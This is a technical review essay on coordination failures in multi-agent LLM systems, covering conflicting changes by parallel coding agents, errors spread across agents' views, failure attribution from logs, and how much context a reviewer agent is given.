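Two agents can follow correct instructions, lose nothing in their messages and still produce parts that don't fit together. Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, describe a program that keeps prices in a database. One agent adds a cache, which stores copies of recent prices, and changes the update function to delete the old copy whenever a price changes. Meanwhile, another agent, working from the original code, adds a function that updates many prices at once by writing straight to the database. Each change works alone, and Git, the standard tool for combining code changes, merges them without a conflict. But after a bulk update lowers a price from 100 to 80, the program still returns the cached price of 100.

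The caching agent's design required every price update to also clear the cache. Neither agent's instructions mentioned this requirement, because it didn't exist until the caching agent chose that design. MAST's percentages don't measure how common such conflicts are.

### Yan's argument against parallel agents

Yan (2025) argued in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* that systems should by default avoid having agents make decisions in parallel, because the agents may make conflicting assumptions. His example is a system building a clone of Flappy Bird, a game in which the player steers a bird between green pipes. One subagent builds the moving background and another builds the bird. If each sees only its own brief, the background may look like Super Mario Bros., and the bird may move nothing like the one in the original game. Giving both subagents the full context helps them understand the task, but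 they may still draw in different styles because neither can see what the other is drawing.

The argument rests on three premises:

1. Actions carry implicit decisions. Instructions never settle everything, so an agent that draws a bird also chooses a style.
2. Agents working in parallel cannot see each other's decisions, so some decisions will conflict.
3. Conflicts are hard to repair afterwards. The agent that combines the parts has to deal with the mismatch, and agents in 2025 could not reliably talk out their differences as two engineers would.

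Yan concluded that a single agent should do the work in one sequence, with another model condensing the agent's history when a task is very long. He supported this with Cognition's experience and with examples, not measurements. Each premise can be checked against later experiments.

### How often implicit decisions conflict

Xia and colleagues count a failed test as a sign of conflict only if it passes with each change alone. If F_A and F_B are the sets of tests that fail with changes A and B alone, and F_AB is the set that fails with both, the number of conflict failures is

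|F_AB \ (F_A ∪ F_B)|,

that is, the number of tests in F_AB that are in neither of the other two sets.

One experiment used 36 tasks built around real functions in Django, a Python framework for websites. In each task, a script renamed a function, gave it a new required argument or changed the type of its result, while GPT-5.5 wrote code that called the old version. The script's change and the model's code conflicted in 105 of 108 runs (97%).

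Tasks from Django's history gave almost the opposite result. Agents worked on 417 pairs of changes that Django's developers had made and accepted, and only 1 of 834 runs showed a conflict. An earlier grading method had suggested many more conflicts, partly because it ran fewer tests on each change alone than on the two combined, so some faults in a single change looked like conflicts.

Neither result shows how often conflicts occur in ordinary work. The researchers designed the constructed tasks to produce conflicts, whereas Django's reviewers may already have made the historical changes compatible. The study also kept only historical pairs whose human-written versions merged cleanly, which excluded about 36% of candidate pairs in one representative batch. The first premise therefore holds, but whether implicit decisions cause problems depends on how closely the tasks are connected.

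### Giving parallel agents a way to talk

An obvious remedy is to let the agents tell each other what they have decided. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) tests this on 652 programming tasks. Each task has two compatible features that usually require changes to overlapping code. Two agents each receive one feature and a separate copy of the code, and they can message each other at any time. When they finish, software merges their changes and runs the tests for both features.

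A single GPT-5 agent implementing both features succeeded in 315 tasks, while two GPT-5 agents succeeded in 183, 42% fewer. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the number fell from 307 to 168. Khatua and colleagues report an average drop of 30% in their abstract, but in their counts, the total for all five models fell 46%, from 1,039 to 558.

Messages did not improve the final result. GPT-5 pairs succeeded in 27.9% of tasks with or without them. Messages did help the agents avoid editing the same lines. With a plain Git merge, GPT-5 pairs succeeded in 20.4% of tasks with messages and 13.9% without, but the difference disappeared once software had resolved the simpler merge conflicts.

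In one task, two agents extended a function that groups items in a list. One had to add an option for case-sensitive grouping, and the other an option for reverse order. They exchanged more than 3,000 words in 10 messages, mostly about which lines each would edit. The first agent mentioned that case-sensitive grouping should be off by default, but the second later reported it as on, and neither checked the other's code. The experiment's instructions may have encouraged this focus on lines, because they required agents to divide files by line range and prevent merge conflicts, but not to agree on default values.

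Agents also failed to act on what they had read. Khatua and colleagues examined 50 failed runs by hand. In 42% of them, the main cause was that one agent had clearly said what it was doing and the other worked as if it had not. An agent can learn of a decision and still make an incompatible one, so the second premise is too narrow.

Complete messages between agents can prevent conflicts. When Xia and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a short, accurate description of the other change in the Django tasks, 82% of runs avoided the failure. However, they generated that description from a finished change, whereas an agent working in parallel often has only a plan or half-written code to describe.

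Conflicts may also increase in larger teams. On 46 CooperBench tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some of this decline would occur even without conflicts if each extra agent adds another feature that has to work. If features succeed independently, the two-agent result implies a success rate of √0.686 ≈ 0.83 per feature, so three agents would succeed 57% of the time and four 47%. The observed rates were lower, though the experiment was small.

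### Working in turn instead of in parallel

In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison with Claude Opus 4.8, a newer model. Two developers independently send requests to their own agents. In "complementary" tasks, the two agents' parts have to agree on an interface. They conflict if, for example, one agent writes a function that returns a list while the other writes code that expects a dictionary. In "contradictory" tasks, both requests change the same code in ways that fail when simply combined, although a careful solution can satisfy both.

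The table gives the share of tasks in which the final code met both requests, for 85 tasks in total.

| Arrangement | Contradictory tasks | Complementary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% |
| Two agents in parallel, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| In parallel, told that another agent exists | 26% | 60% |
| In parallel, with free messages | 20% | 63% |
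| In parallel, with messages at set checkpoints | 22% | 71% |
| In parallel, with messages and the other's request | 56% | 83% |

Having the agents work in turn recovered most of the loss on contradictory tasks and cost about the same as having them work in parallel. The later agent saw only the edited files, never the other developer's request, but could apparently infer enough of the earlier decisions from the code to build on them. Six other combinations of software and open-weight models showed the same pattern, averaging 19% on contradictory tasks when agents worked in parallel and 60% when they worked in turn.

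Giving each parallel agent the other's request also recovered most of the loss, but on contradictory tasks it cost 2.74 times as much as using a single agent. This setup is an imperfect test of communication because both agents were instructed to solve both problems.

The later agent overwrote the earlier work more often when it could also read the history of the earlier edits, in 30% of handoffs compared with 15% without the history. In the transcripts, agents often appeared to mistake those edits for failed attempts at their own task and replace them. This counts against Yan's advice to share full traces, although an edit history contains less than a full trace and omits the earlier agent's reasons for each change.

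### Repairing conflicts at the merge

Having a model resolve merge conflicts between the finished parts recovered little in Mediratta and colleagues' experiment. Unaware Opus agents on contradictory tasks succeeded 14% of the time with a Git merge and 16% when a model also tried to resolve the conflicts. With the open-weight models, the same step raised success from 9% to 19%. But this is a weak test of the third premise, because the merging model was a small one that Khatua and colleagues had trained to clean up trivial conflicts, and in their design it reads only the conflicting lines and a few lines around them. A strong agent that can read and run the whole program might do much better.

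Some conflicts are easy to detect. In 58% of the failures on contradictory tasks, each agent's part passed its own tests but no combination passed. Git reported a merge conflict in 98% of these cases, which would alert a developer to the problem. Failures on complementary tasks are harder to detect. In 53% of them, the code merged cleanly but then broke because of a mismatched name, function call or data format.

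A builder could also try to prevent conflicts by deciding in advance which tasks may run in parallel. *Claim Plane* (2026) tested such a check on pairs of CooperBench tasks. On pairs with a known conflict, agents working in parallel passed 3 of 45 runs, and agents working in turn passed 27. On pairs without one, each arrangement passed 18 of 45, so running only these pairs in parallel would not have lowered the pass rate. However, the fixed version of the check got its good results by almost never allowing parallel work, and it blocked 42 of the 45 runs without a known conflict from running in parallel. A more flexible version allowed parallel work more often but passed only 5 of those 45 runs.

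### The single-writer rule

In April 2026, Yan revised his position, arguing that several agents can usefully contribute to a task as long as only one of them writes. Subagents can search the web or the code, a stronger model can give advice, and a reviewer can report bugs. These helpers also make implicit decisions, but their decisions affect the product only if the writer adopts them. According to Yan, swarms of agents that write in parallel still see little real use.

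Cognition's own product does not strictly follow this rule, because the Devins working under a manager may each write a part. The manager then has to divide the work so that their decisions don't conflict. Yan considers this workable but gives no measurements.

Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, measured how much parallel writers help when one main agent coordinates them. An agent had to build a whole program from a specification, either alone or with up to 20 subagents working on the same files. On randomly chosen tasks, subagents raised the share of hidden tests passed by about 1 to 5 percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. At equal cost, the single agent did as well or better. Parallel writing was rarely worth the money, but it did not generally ruin these programs, contrary to what a strict reading of Yan's 2025 argument would predict.

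The gains were larger on some hard tasks, though not necessarily because the work was parallel. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol had to rebuild a database tool and could run the original program for comparison. It passed 47% of the hidden tests alone and 77% with subagents. Adding a one-sentence instruction to examine the original program's behaviour first raised the single agent's score to 75%. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol passed 88% alone without that instruction, and subagents added only 2 points.

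### Large projects with many writers

Two projects from early 2026 seem to contradict the single-writer rule. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents at Anthropic, running Claude Opus 4.6, wrote a 100,000-line compiler over two weeks at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler can build the Linux kernel and passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

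The agents had no orchestrator or messaging tool. Each claimed a task by writing a small file to a shared folder, worked on its own copy of the code, and merged the others' changes before submitting its own. Merge conflicts were frequent, but Carlini reports that the agents could resolve them. This is evidence against the third premise, at least where the merging agent can test the result.

As long as many separate tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one. This stopped working with the Linux kernel, because building it was effectively a single test. All the agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this with a new test that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the kernel then failed, the fault involved the selected files, and further runs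 could narrow it down. This let agents work on different bugs in different files. Some pairs of files still worked separately but failed together, so finding those faults required testing combinations.

In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes how agents at the software company Cursor built a web browser in about a week, writing over a million lines of code. At first, all agents had equal status and claimed tasks through a shared file with locks. Twenty agents achieved only as much as two or three because most were waiting. Removing the locks solved that problem, but the agents avoided hard tasks and made small, safe changes. Cursor finally had planners create tasks, workers carry them out and a judge decide after each cycle whether to continue. Hundreds of workers submitted changes to the same code with few conflicts. Cursor also removed an agent that integrated the work,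 because it caused more delays than it prevented and the workers could handle conflicts themselves.

Yan points out that such projects have "a simple, verifiable success criterion", which most real software lacks. For the compiler, test suites and GCC settled many questions that agents would otherwise have answered differently from one another. Browsers have public standards, and Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, called the test suites for those standards a "cheat code" for building a browser with AI.

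### When no test covers the combination

Tests expose a conflict only if they run the combined parts and check the behaviour they disagree on. Mediratta and colleagues gave parallel Opus agents the hidden tests for their own requests, but only 38% of the contradictory pairs produced code that met both requests. A single agent with the tests for both requests succeeded for 98% of the pairs. In the price example, both agents could test their own functions thoroughly and never run a bulk update after a cached lookup.

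Near the end of the compiler project, new features often broke existing ones, so Carlini added automatic checks of every submitted change. The checks could not detect poorly organized code, and agents often rewrote functions that already existed, so he assigned one agent to merge the duplicates and another to criticize the design. He still rated the code well below an expert's. Willison's *The Claude C Compiler* quotes a more positive review by Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler software. Lattner compared the result to a competent textbook implementation. He also expects design to matter more as AI automates coding.

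When Willison opened Google's home page in Cursor's browser, it looked mostly right but had badly styled buttons and a huge, misplaced plus sign. People notice such faults at a glance, but faults inside a large body of code are harder to find. When Cursor's agents moved Cursor's own product from one interface framework to another, they added 266,000 lines and removed 193,000. The result passed the automatic checks, but Lin wrote that it still needed careful review.

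## Errors that no agent is placed to notice

In Xia and colleagues' example of the outdated cached price, neither agent could have found the fault by rereading its own work, because the caching agent's code contained no bulk update and the other agent's code contained no cache. Someone who compared the two changes could have found it. This is an error outside every view, meaning that the agents' combined record is enough to establish that something is wrong, but no single agent's view is.

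More formally, let V₁ to Vₙ be the views of n agents, and let W be the statement that the result is wrong. For an ideal reader,

P(W | Vᵢ) < 1 for every agent i, but P(W | V₁, …, Vₙ) = 1.

The group then has distributed knowledge of the error, as in the two-bit example, although no member knows of it.

The purchase of 600 units meets this definition. The researcher can't tell that $40 is the wrong price, because the firm might want more than 1,000 units. For all the other agents know, the supplier might charge $40 for any quantity, so $24,000 could be the right total. An agent that read both the firm's request and the price page could rule out both possibilities.

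An agent may still suspect such an error, because the definition concerns certainty. The analyst, for example, could have guessed that small orders cost more and asked. The definition also applies to each error separately. No agent could be certain that the total was wrong, but the researcher could have noticed the missing condition, because it could read both prices when it wrote "$40". Another reviewer with the same brief would not have helped, but adding the quantity to the researcher's brief would have put all the evidence in one view. More generally, parts that each look harmless can form a harmful whole, which is why Reid and colleagues warn that a collection of safe agents is not necessarily safe.

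### Similar problems that need other remedies

Three other problems can lead to the same $24,000 recommendation.

Sometimes no record contains evidence of the error, as when the researcher takes the $40 price from an old catalogue and never opens the supplier's price page. In that case, sharing more text between agents cannot help, and someone has to obtain new evidence, for example by asking the supplier for a quote.

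In other cases, one agent has all the evidence but no agent is assigned to check it. Suppose the reviewer receives the price page along with the draft but is still told to check only the arithmetic. It now has enough information to tell that the total is wrong, yet "The arithmetic is correct" is still a correct answer to its brief. An engineer who reads only the messages could not distinguish this case from the original one. The remedy is to make one agent responsible for checking that the price applies to the order.

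An agent may also notice the error but be unable to stop the work. If the reviewer writes that $40 does not apply to 600 units, but the software reads only a field that records whether the arithmetic is correct, the orchestrator still sends the recommendation. A more capable reviewer would not prevent this. The reviewer needs a way to object, and the orchestrator needs a rule against sending a draft while an objection is open. Without that rule, a later handoff could weaken the objection or other agents could override it.

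An engineer can separate these cases by checking whether the combined record contains the evidence, whether any one agent's view contains all of it, and whether that agent mentioned the problem. When the agents belong to different companies, the combined record may not be available to anyone.

### How an error spreads

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a typical sequence in which one agent makes a planning error, another acts reasonably on the result, and a third exposes the error when it finally runs a check. Blaming the third agent would confuse finding the error with causing it. In the purchase example, the analyst and the writer both worked correctly from the $40 price they were given. By the time the reviewer started, that price appeared in both the calculation and the draft. The reviewer could mistake this for two sources agreeing, although both figures came from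 one message.

Agreement can also make agents less likely to use contrary evidence. In the debates that Pitre and colleagues studied, individual reasoning errors were most common in the first round. Errors of agreement increased in the second, once agents had read each other's answers, and in later rounds agents more often failed to recover. Agents that had agreed too early later ignored a tool's result in 11.6% of cases, 2.79 times the rate in a baseline matched by round and length of debate. This doesn't prove that the early agreement was the cause.

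*From Spark to Fire* (2026) models this spread in the way epidemiologists model an infection. While few agents hold the error, each round multiplies its extent by approximately

(1 − δ) + βρ(A).

An error grows if βρ(A) is greater than δ, where β is the rate at which an agent adopts the error from another, δ is the rate at which agents drop it, and ρ(A) is the largest eigenvalue of A, the matrix that records who reads whom. This eigenvalue is higher when agents read more of each other's messages.

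For example, if five agents all read one another, ρ(A) is 4. With an invented adoption rate of β = 0.1 and correction rate of δ = 0.3, the factor is 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1, so the error spreads. If δ rises to 0.5, the factor is 0.9 and the error dies out. For an error outside every agent's view, δ is probably close to zero because no agent has conclusive evidence against it, so even a low adoption rate would let it spread.

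### Error amplification in different layouts

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares a single agent with four multi-agent layouts, using nine models, six benchmarks and equal computing budgets. In the independent layout, agents work separately and the software joins their outputs without comparing them. In the centralized layout, an orchestrator directs the subagents and checks their work. In the decentralized layout, agents debate one another. The hybrid layout combines an orchestrator with some direct messages between subagents.

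The study reports that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centralized ones 4.4 times. Independent agents can't have given 17.2 times as many wrong answers, because a single agent failed on 53.4% of tasks, and a system that failed on every task would have only 1.87 times as many failures. The last column below divides each layout's average failure rate by the single agent's.

| Layout | Average success rate | Reported amplification | Failures relative to a single agent |
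|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Decentralized | 47.7% | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 5.1 | 1.03 |
| Centralized | 46.3% | 4.4 | 1.01 |

Kim and colleagues put the ratio of failure rates at about 1.1 to 1.3, perhaps because they averaged it differently. Either way, the differences in final results are far smaller than one would expect from the amplification figures.

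The study defines amplification as the extra computation caused by coordination failures, estimated from the tokens in the traces. This definition is hard to reconcile with the results, because independent agents have the highest reported amplification even though they do not communicate and the study records no coordination failures for them.

Kim and colleagues also used a single amplification figure for each layout across all six benchmarks, so their statistical model can't fully separate amplification from other differences between layouts. In that model, amplification had no significant effect by itself. Its interaction with the single agent's success rate was significant, but not after correction for multiple tests.

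In the same study, agents failed to use previously established information at a rate of 24.1% in the independent layout, 11.2% in the decentralized one and 8.3% in the centralized one. Layouts in which agents or an orchestrator checked the work averaged 22.7% fewer factual errors than a single agent, while independent agents had 4.6% more. These results suggest that an orchestrator can help by bringing facts together.

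*From Spark to Fire*, by contrast, reports experiments in which errors quickly saturated systems with a central hub and built up more slowly in decentralized ones. The two findings are compatible, because a hub can either stop an error or forward it to everyone. In the purchase example, the orchestrator forwarded "$40" because it had never received the price page.

### Finding the cause in a log

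An engineer with every agent's trace has enough information to tell that the purchase total is wrong, but finding the relevant passages and working out which step caused the failure is still difficult. Researchers call this task failure attribution.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected 184 logs of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems in the Who&When dataset. They define a decisive error as a mistake that, if corrected, would have made the run succeed. If a run has several, they choose the earliest. Three experts spent 84.3 hours labelling the logs, about 27 minutes per log, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. When an agent had failed to find something on the web, the experts had to visit the sites to check whether the information was there.

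Among the automatic methods using GPT-4o, reading the whole log at once was best at naming the right agent. It was correct in 53.5% of cases, while random guessing would have averaged about 21%. But it named the right step in only 8.7% of cases, which is worse than the roughly 12% expected from guessing. Going through the log one step at a time was best at naming the step, at 14.2%. On logs of 93 to 130 steps, every method's accuracy at naming the step was close to zero.

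The methods were more useful across many logs. On the longer logs, every method identified the agent that most often made the decisive error, which could help a builder decide what to improve.

Attributing failures was difficult partly because these logs contain what the agents wrote but not what they read. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimate that developers cannot reliably attribute at least 21% of the Who&When failures using such logs. They built TraceElephant, a collection of 220 failed runs that includes each agent's inputs and settings.

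An agent that searched the complete traces named the right component in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. Without the inputs and settings, these scores fell to 54% and 17%. Complete traces therefore help a great deal, but the agent still usually picked the wrong step. In these tests, the agent had the correct answer to the task. Without that answer, its accuracy with complete traces fell to 59.1% for the component and 26.1% for the step.

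Every run in TraceElephant had failed, so the scores don't show whether a judge would notice an error in a run that looked successful.

### The best results of 2026

Newer models are much better at this task. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial models on part of Who&When. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead trained a small model to find the decisive step from the internal activations of a language model reading the log. The table gives the share of logs in which each approach named the right step.

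| Who&When logs | Best GPT-4o result, 2025 | Best commercial model, 2026 | ReCast, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short (about 9 steps on average) | 25.5% | 52.4% (GPT-5.6 Terra) | 45.4% |
| Long (about 29 steps on average) | 8.8% | 39.3% (Claude Opus 4.8) | 33.3% |

The columns are not strictly comparable, because the commercial models' percentages imply that they were scored on only 63 short and 28 long logs. A different result on one long log would change a model's score by 3.6 percentage points. Claude Opus 5 named the right agent most often, on 66.7% of short logs and 82.1% of long ones. The long logs all come from one system, in which the web-browsing agent made more decisive errors than any other, so naming that agent is a good guess.

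On TraceElephant, ReCast identified the right step in 35.7% of runs from one system and 27.0% from another. A list of candidates may be more useful than a single answer, because the right step was among ReCast's top five in 78% of runs from the first system.

Zheng and colleagues also found that small models' activations contain more information about the faulty step than their answers do. On short logs, a simple classifier trained on the activations of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model found the step in 47.6% of cases, while the best prompting method found it in 14.3% with the same model. Missing information therefore doesn't fully explain the model's poor answers. But the classifier may have partly learned where the labelled steps tend to occur, which *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) identifies as the main confounder in such tests.

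Much higher scores exist, but mainly on easier material. ReCast reached 91.4% on Who&When Pro, a benchmark for locating errors that researchers have inserted into runs. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in one part of this benchmark, inserting the error leaves no reasoning after the faulty step, so choosing the last step with reasoning finds the error 99.7% of the time. ReCast trained on other runs from Who&When Pro, so it could have learned such cues.

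### When a failure has more than one cause

Some of the low scores may be due more to ambiguity in the question than to mistakes by the judges. In the purchase example, the orchestrator could have prevented the wrong total by including the quantity in the researcher's brief, and the researcher could have prevented it by including the condition in its message. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the error would be the brief, because it came earlier. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) traces a false value back to the step where valid inputs first produced it, so under its method the error would be the researcher's "$40".

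Chen and colleagues blame a later agent if it was explicitly responsible for catching the mistake and missed it. They would blame the reviewer, for example, if its brief had told it to check the price against the supplier's page. Different answers about where the fault lies lead to different repairs, and none of them is simply wrong. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore treats disagreement between annotators as information about the failure instead of noise.

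Automatic attribution methods also make many of their mistakes on failures with several causes. In *AgentEval* (2026), 28% of attributions were incorrect. In 41% of those, independent earlier failures had converged at a single step, and in another 33%, the true cause was at least three steps before the problem appeared. An error that no agent is placed to notice can easily combine both difficulties, since the missing pieces of information may come from different agents and the wrong result may appear only later.

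According to *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026), a reader of a finished log cannot tell whether something caused the failure or merely occurred alongside it. As with omitted facts, the test is to rerun the task with the suspected step changed. One changed run is not enough, because language models can produce different results from the same starting point. The method in *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) therefore repeats a step many times and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts, although its tests used artificial cases with known causes. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, letting the judge rerun parts of the task raised its accuracy at identifying the step responsible only from 30.3% to 33.3%.

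## Reviewer agents that see the output but not how it was made

In the purchase of 600 units, the reviewer could not detect the wrong price because it never received the supplier's price page. Yet some builders deliberately give a reviewer very little information, because they believe it finds more problems when it can't see how the output was made.

### What each view can reveal

The smallest view a builder can give a reviewer is the output alone, such as a draft recommendation or a change to a program. The builder can add the specification (the original request and any attached requirements) or a summary by the producer (the agent or agents that made the output). The largest view is the full trace, including the request and every document the agents opened.

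The table shows which of five kinds of error can be found from each view, with a variant of the purchase as an example of each error. "Yes" means an ideal reader could find the error from that view, though a language model may still miss it.

| Error | Example | Output alone | Output and specification | Output and producer's summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip in the output | The draft gives 600 × $40 as $25,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
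| Departure from the specification | The firm asked for a total cost, but the draft gives only a unit price | No | Yes | Only if the summary repeats the requirement | Yes |
| Bad source | The $40 comes from an old catalogue | Only if the output names the source | Only if the output names the source | Only if the output or summary names the source | Yes |
| Dropped condition | The $40 applies only above 1,000 units | No | No | Only if the summary keeps the condition | Yes |
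| Wrong goal | The agents seek the lowest unit price, but the firm wants the lowest total cost | No | Only if the specification states the purpose | Rarely, because the producer describes its own reading of the goal | Only if the trace states the purpose |

The error in the original example is the dropped condition. The draft, the firm's request and the researcher's message are all consistent with a price of $40, and only the full trace contains the price page.

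However, the reviewer doesn't need the whole trace to find this error. If it has the firm's request and can open the supplier's price page, it can find the quantity and the $55 price without reading the agents' messages to each other. A reviewer can therefore check the evidence behind an output without learning how the producer reasoned about it.

### The case for a clean context

A reviewer has a clean context if it starts a new conversation without the producer's history. Yan reports that Devin Review, Cognition's reviewing agent, finds an average of two bugs in each change that the coding agent Devin writes. About 58% of these bugs are severe, such as logic errors, missing edge cases and security flaws. Yan says the review works best when the two agents share no context beforehand.

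One of his reasons is that a reviewer without the specification does not inherit the producer's framing. It has to work backwards from the code and may question something the coding agent took for granted. For example, if a user told the coding agent to use an insecure method, the agent may have complied. The reviewer may report the method as a flaw, which it might be less likely to do if it had read the user's instruction.

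Yan's other reason is that a coding agent has a long context after hours of work, and models often do worse as their context grows. The reviewer starts with only the change and looks up whatever else it needs.

Cognition published no method for these figures and no control group, such as reviewers that had read the coding agent's history. The figures therefore suggest that review finds bugs, but not that a clean context is the reason. Yan does not state how many changes the average covers, who confirmed the bugs, or how many the reviewer missed. He also reports that further rounds of review often find new bugs, so one round can miss some.

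### What a clean reviewer cannot know

A reviewer that sees only the output cannot tell what the user asked for, what a handoff dropped or why the producer made a particular choice, so it may report a deliberate choice as a mistake. To address this, Cognition has Devin filter the reviewer's findings using its context on the user's instructions and earlier decisions. Yan considers this filtering essential for avoiding endless rounds of review and work the user did not want.

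The filter also lets the producer overrule the reviewer even when the producer's own information is wrong. In the purchase example, a clean reviewer might ask whether the $40 price applies to such a small order. The writer's brief gives that price without conditions, so the writer could dismiss the question as already settled.

Sometimes a reviewer has enough information but checks too little. Cemri and colleagues describe a chess program made with ChatDev, a framework in which agents play roles in a software company. The program passed superficial checks, such as whether the code compiled, but it was unusable because no agent had checked it against the rules of chess. Those rules are public, so a reviewer could have found the fault without knowing how the program was made. Many reviewers in MAST's traces made only superficial checks even when told to be thorough, and verification failures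 account for almost a quarter of MAST's labels.

Adding a check against the overall goal raised ChatDev's success rate by 15.6 percentage points on 30 programming tasks, or about five tasks. It is unclear how much of this gain came from the goal check itself, because the detailed account of the experiment describes two changes. One rewrote the agents' role instructions and told reviewers to look for edge cases specific to the task. The other sent work back for further rounds until the chief technology officer agent confirmed that it satisfied the reviews. Better role instructions alone raised success by 9.4 points, and extra rounds could help even without a better check.

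Cemri and colleagues also tested a reviewer that could read how the answer was produced. On 200 school-level mathematics problems, they replaced a pair of agents with a solver, a programmer and a verifier that reviewed the whole discussion. With GPT-4o, the three agents did significantly better than the original pair (p = 0.03). With GPT-4, the small gain could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.4).

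### Reviewing with and without the producer's history

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) directly compared different views. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of work in Korean: 10 programs, 10 technical tutorials and 10 presentation scripts. Five errors, such as a wrong fact, a contradiction or an important omission, were then planted in each piece. The same model reviewed every piece three times under each of four conditions.

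In the table, precision is the share of reported problems that matched a planted error, recall is the share of planted errors that the reviewer found, and F1 combines the two.

| What the reviewer could read | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output alone, in a new session | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Full history, in the original session | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Request and output, in a new session | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
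| Full history and a first review, in the original session | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

Only the difference between the first and last rows is statistically significant across the three runs. A second review therefore appears to work better in a new session than in the old one, but the experiment does not establish that a clean review beats a single review with the full history. The clean reviewer found slightly fewer of the planted errors, and its higher F1 came from raising fewer false alarms.

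The first version of Song's paper claimed that the clean review was better than all three alternatives. That result came from the first run, in which the clean review scored 37.2%, compared with 25.0% and 23.7% in the next two runs. Song later excluded one full-history run because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. All three differences would have been significant if that run had stayed in, so the conclusion depends heavily on the decision to exclude it. Language also complicates the comparison, because the same-session reviews were in Korean and most of the clean ones were in English.

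The design is also a weak test of Yan's argument about framing. Song added the errors to finished work, so the producer's reasoning did not cause them. A reviewer that read the history could not pick up a mistaken assumption behind them, though it might in the purchase example.

Precision still matters, because someone has to check every finding. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe how OpenAI weighs the value of a finding from its code reviewer:

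value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

If a correct finding saves 60 minutes, checking any finding takes 10, and a false alarm wastes another 5, then at the clean reviewer's precision of 31.5%, the average finding saves 18.9 − 10 − 3.4 = 5.5 minutes. At 26.2%, the precision of the single review with full history, it saves about 2 minutes. At 21.0%, it loses more than a minute. These times are invented, and Song's precision figures are probably too low, because the scoring counted real defects as false alarms unless they were among the planted errors.

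### Adding the request or the surrounding code

A follow-up, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), had three other models review the same work with and without the original request. GPT-5.4 scored an F1 of 32.3% with the request and 32.1% without it. Without the request, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 26.8% to 29.0%, and the score of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, rose from 24.0% to 27.0%. Song did not test these differences for significance, and Flash's gain shrinks from 3.0 points to 0.9 if failed reviews count as finding nothing.

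These results provide little support for hiding the request from a strong reviewer. They also don't show that the request is useless, because a reviewer can find a false fact or a contradiction without it. A better test would plant errors that a reviewer can catch only by knowing the request, such as a program that works well but doesn't do what was requested.

A code reviewer may also need to know how a change affects the rest of the program. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) tested eight models on 100 proposed changes to open-source software and compared the models' comments with those of the human reviewers. The smallest view contained the change and a short machine-written summary of it. A larger view added related code, and the largest also added outlines of the tests.

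All eight models scored best with the smallest view, finding 21% to 31% of the problems that people had reported. Claude Sonnet 4.6's overall score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.190 to 0.135 with the related code and to 0.122 with the test outlines. Surprisingly, adding the related code lowered its score most, from 0.22 to 0.10, on changes whose problems depended on surrounding code in the same file. Length alone is unlikely to explain the drops, because the views ranged only from about 2,000 to 2,500 tokens.

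Kumar concludes that models have trouble focusing on the changed lines when they also see other code. The scoring may also contribute, because more context could lead a model to find real problems that no human reviewer had mentioned. These problems earned no credit, and a model that reported too many of them lost points.

OpenAI, by contrast, found that GPT-5 reviewed code better when it could choose what to read. People judged its comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. When GPT-5 saw only the change, it found many serious problems but also raised many false alarms. When it could search the whole codebase and run the code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms.

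Whether reviewers receive fixed context or have tools to look it up may explain much of the disagreement. In one failed case in *AACR-Bench* (2026), a search method gave the reviewer irrelevant code, so it could reliably catch only problems visible in the change itself. The analysis of that case favours agents that look up context when they need it. Context chosen in advance can still help. In *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation* (2026), adding nearby code and similar past changes raised the main score by 3.76 percentage points when the model listed every issue it found. The gain was only 1.16 points when the model reported just the most important issue, because it had less opportunity to use the extra material.

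### When the same model produces and reviews

A reviewer with a clean context may still run the same model as the producer, which could make its review less independent in two ways. The reviewer may show self-preference, a tendency to judge one's own work too favourably. The reviewer and producer may also have correlated errors, meaning that they tend to make or miss the same mistakes, which can happen with different models too.

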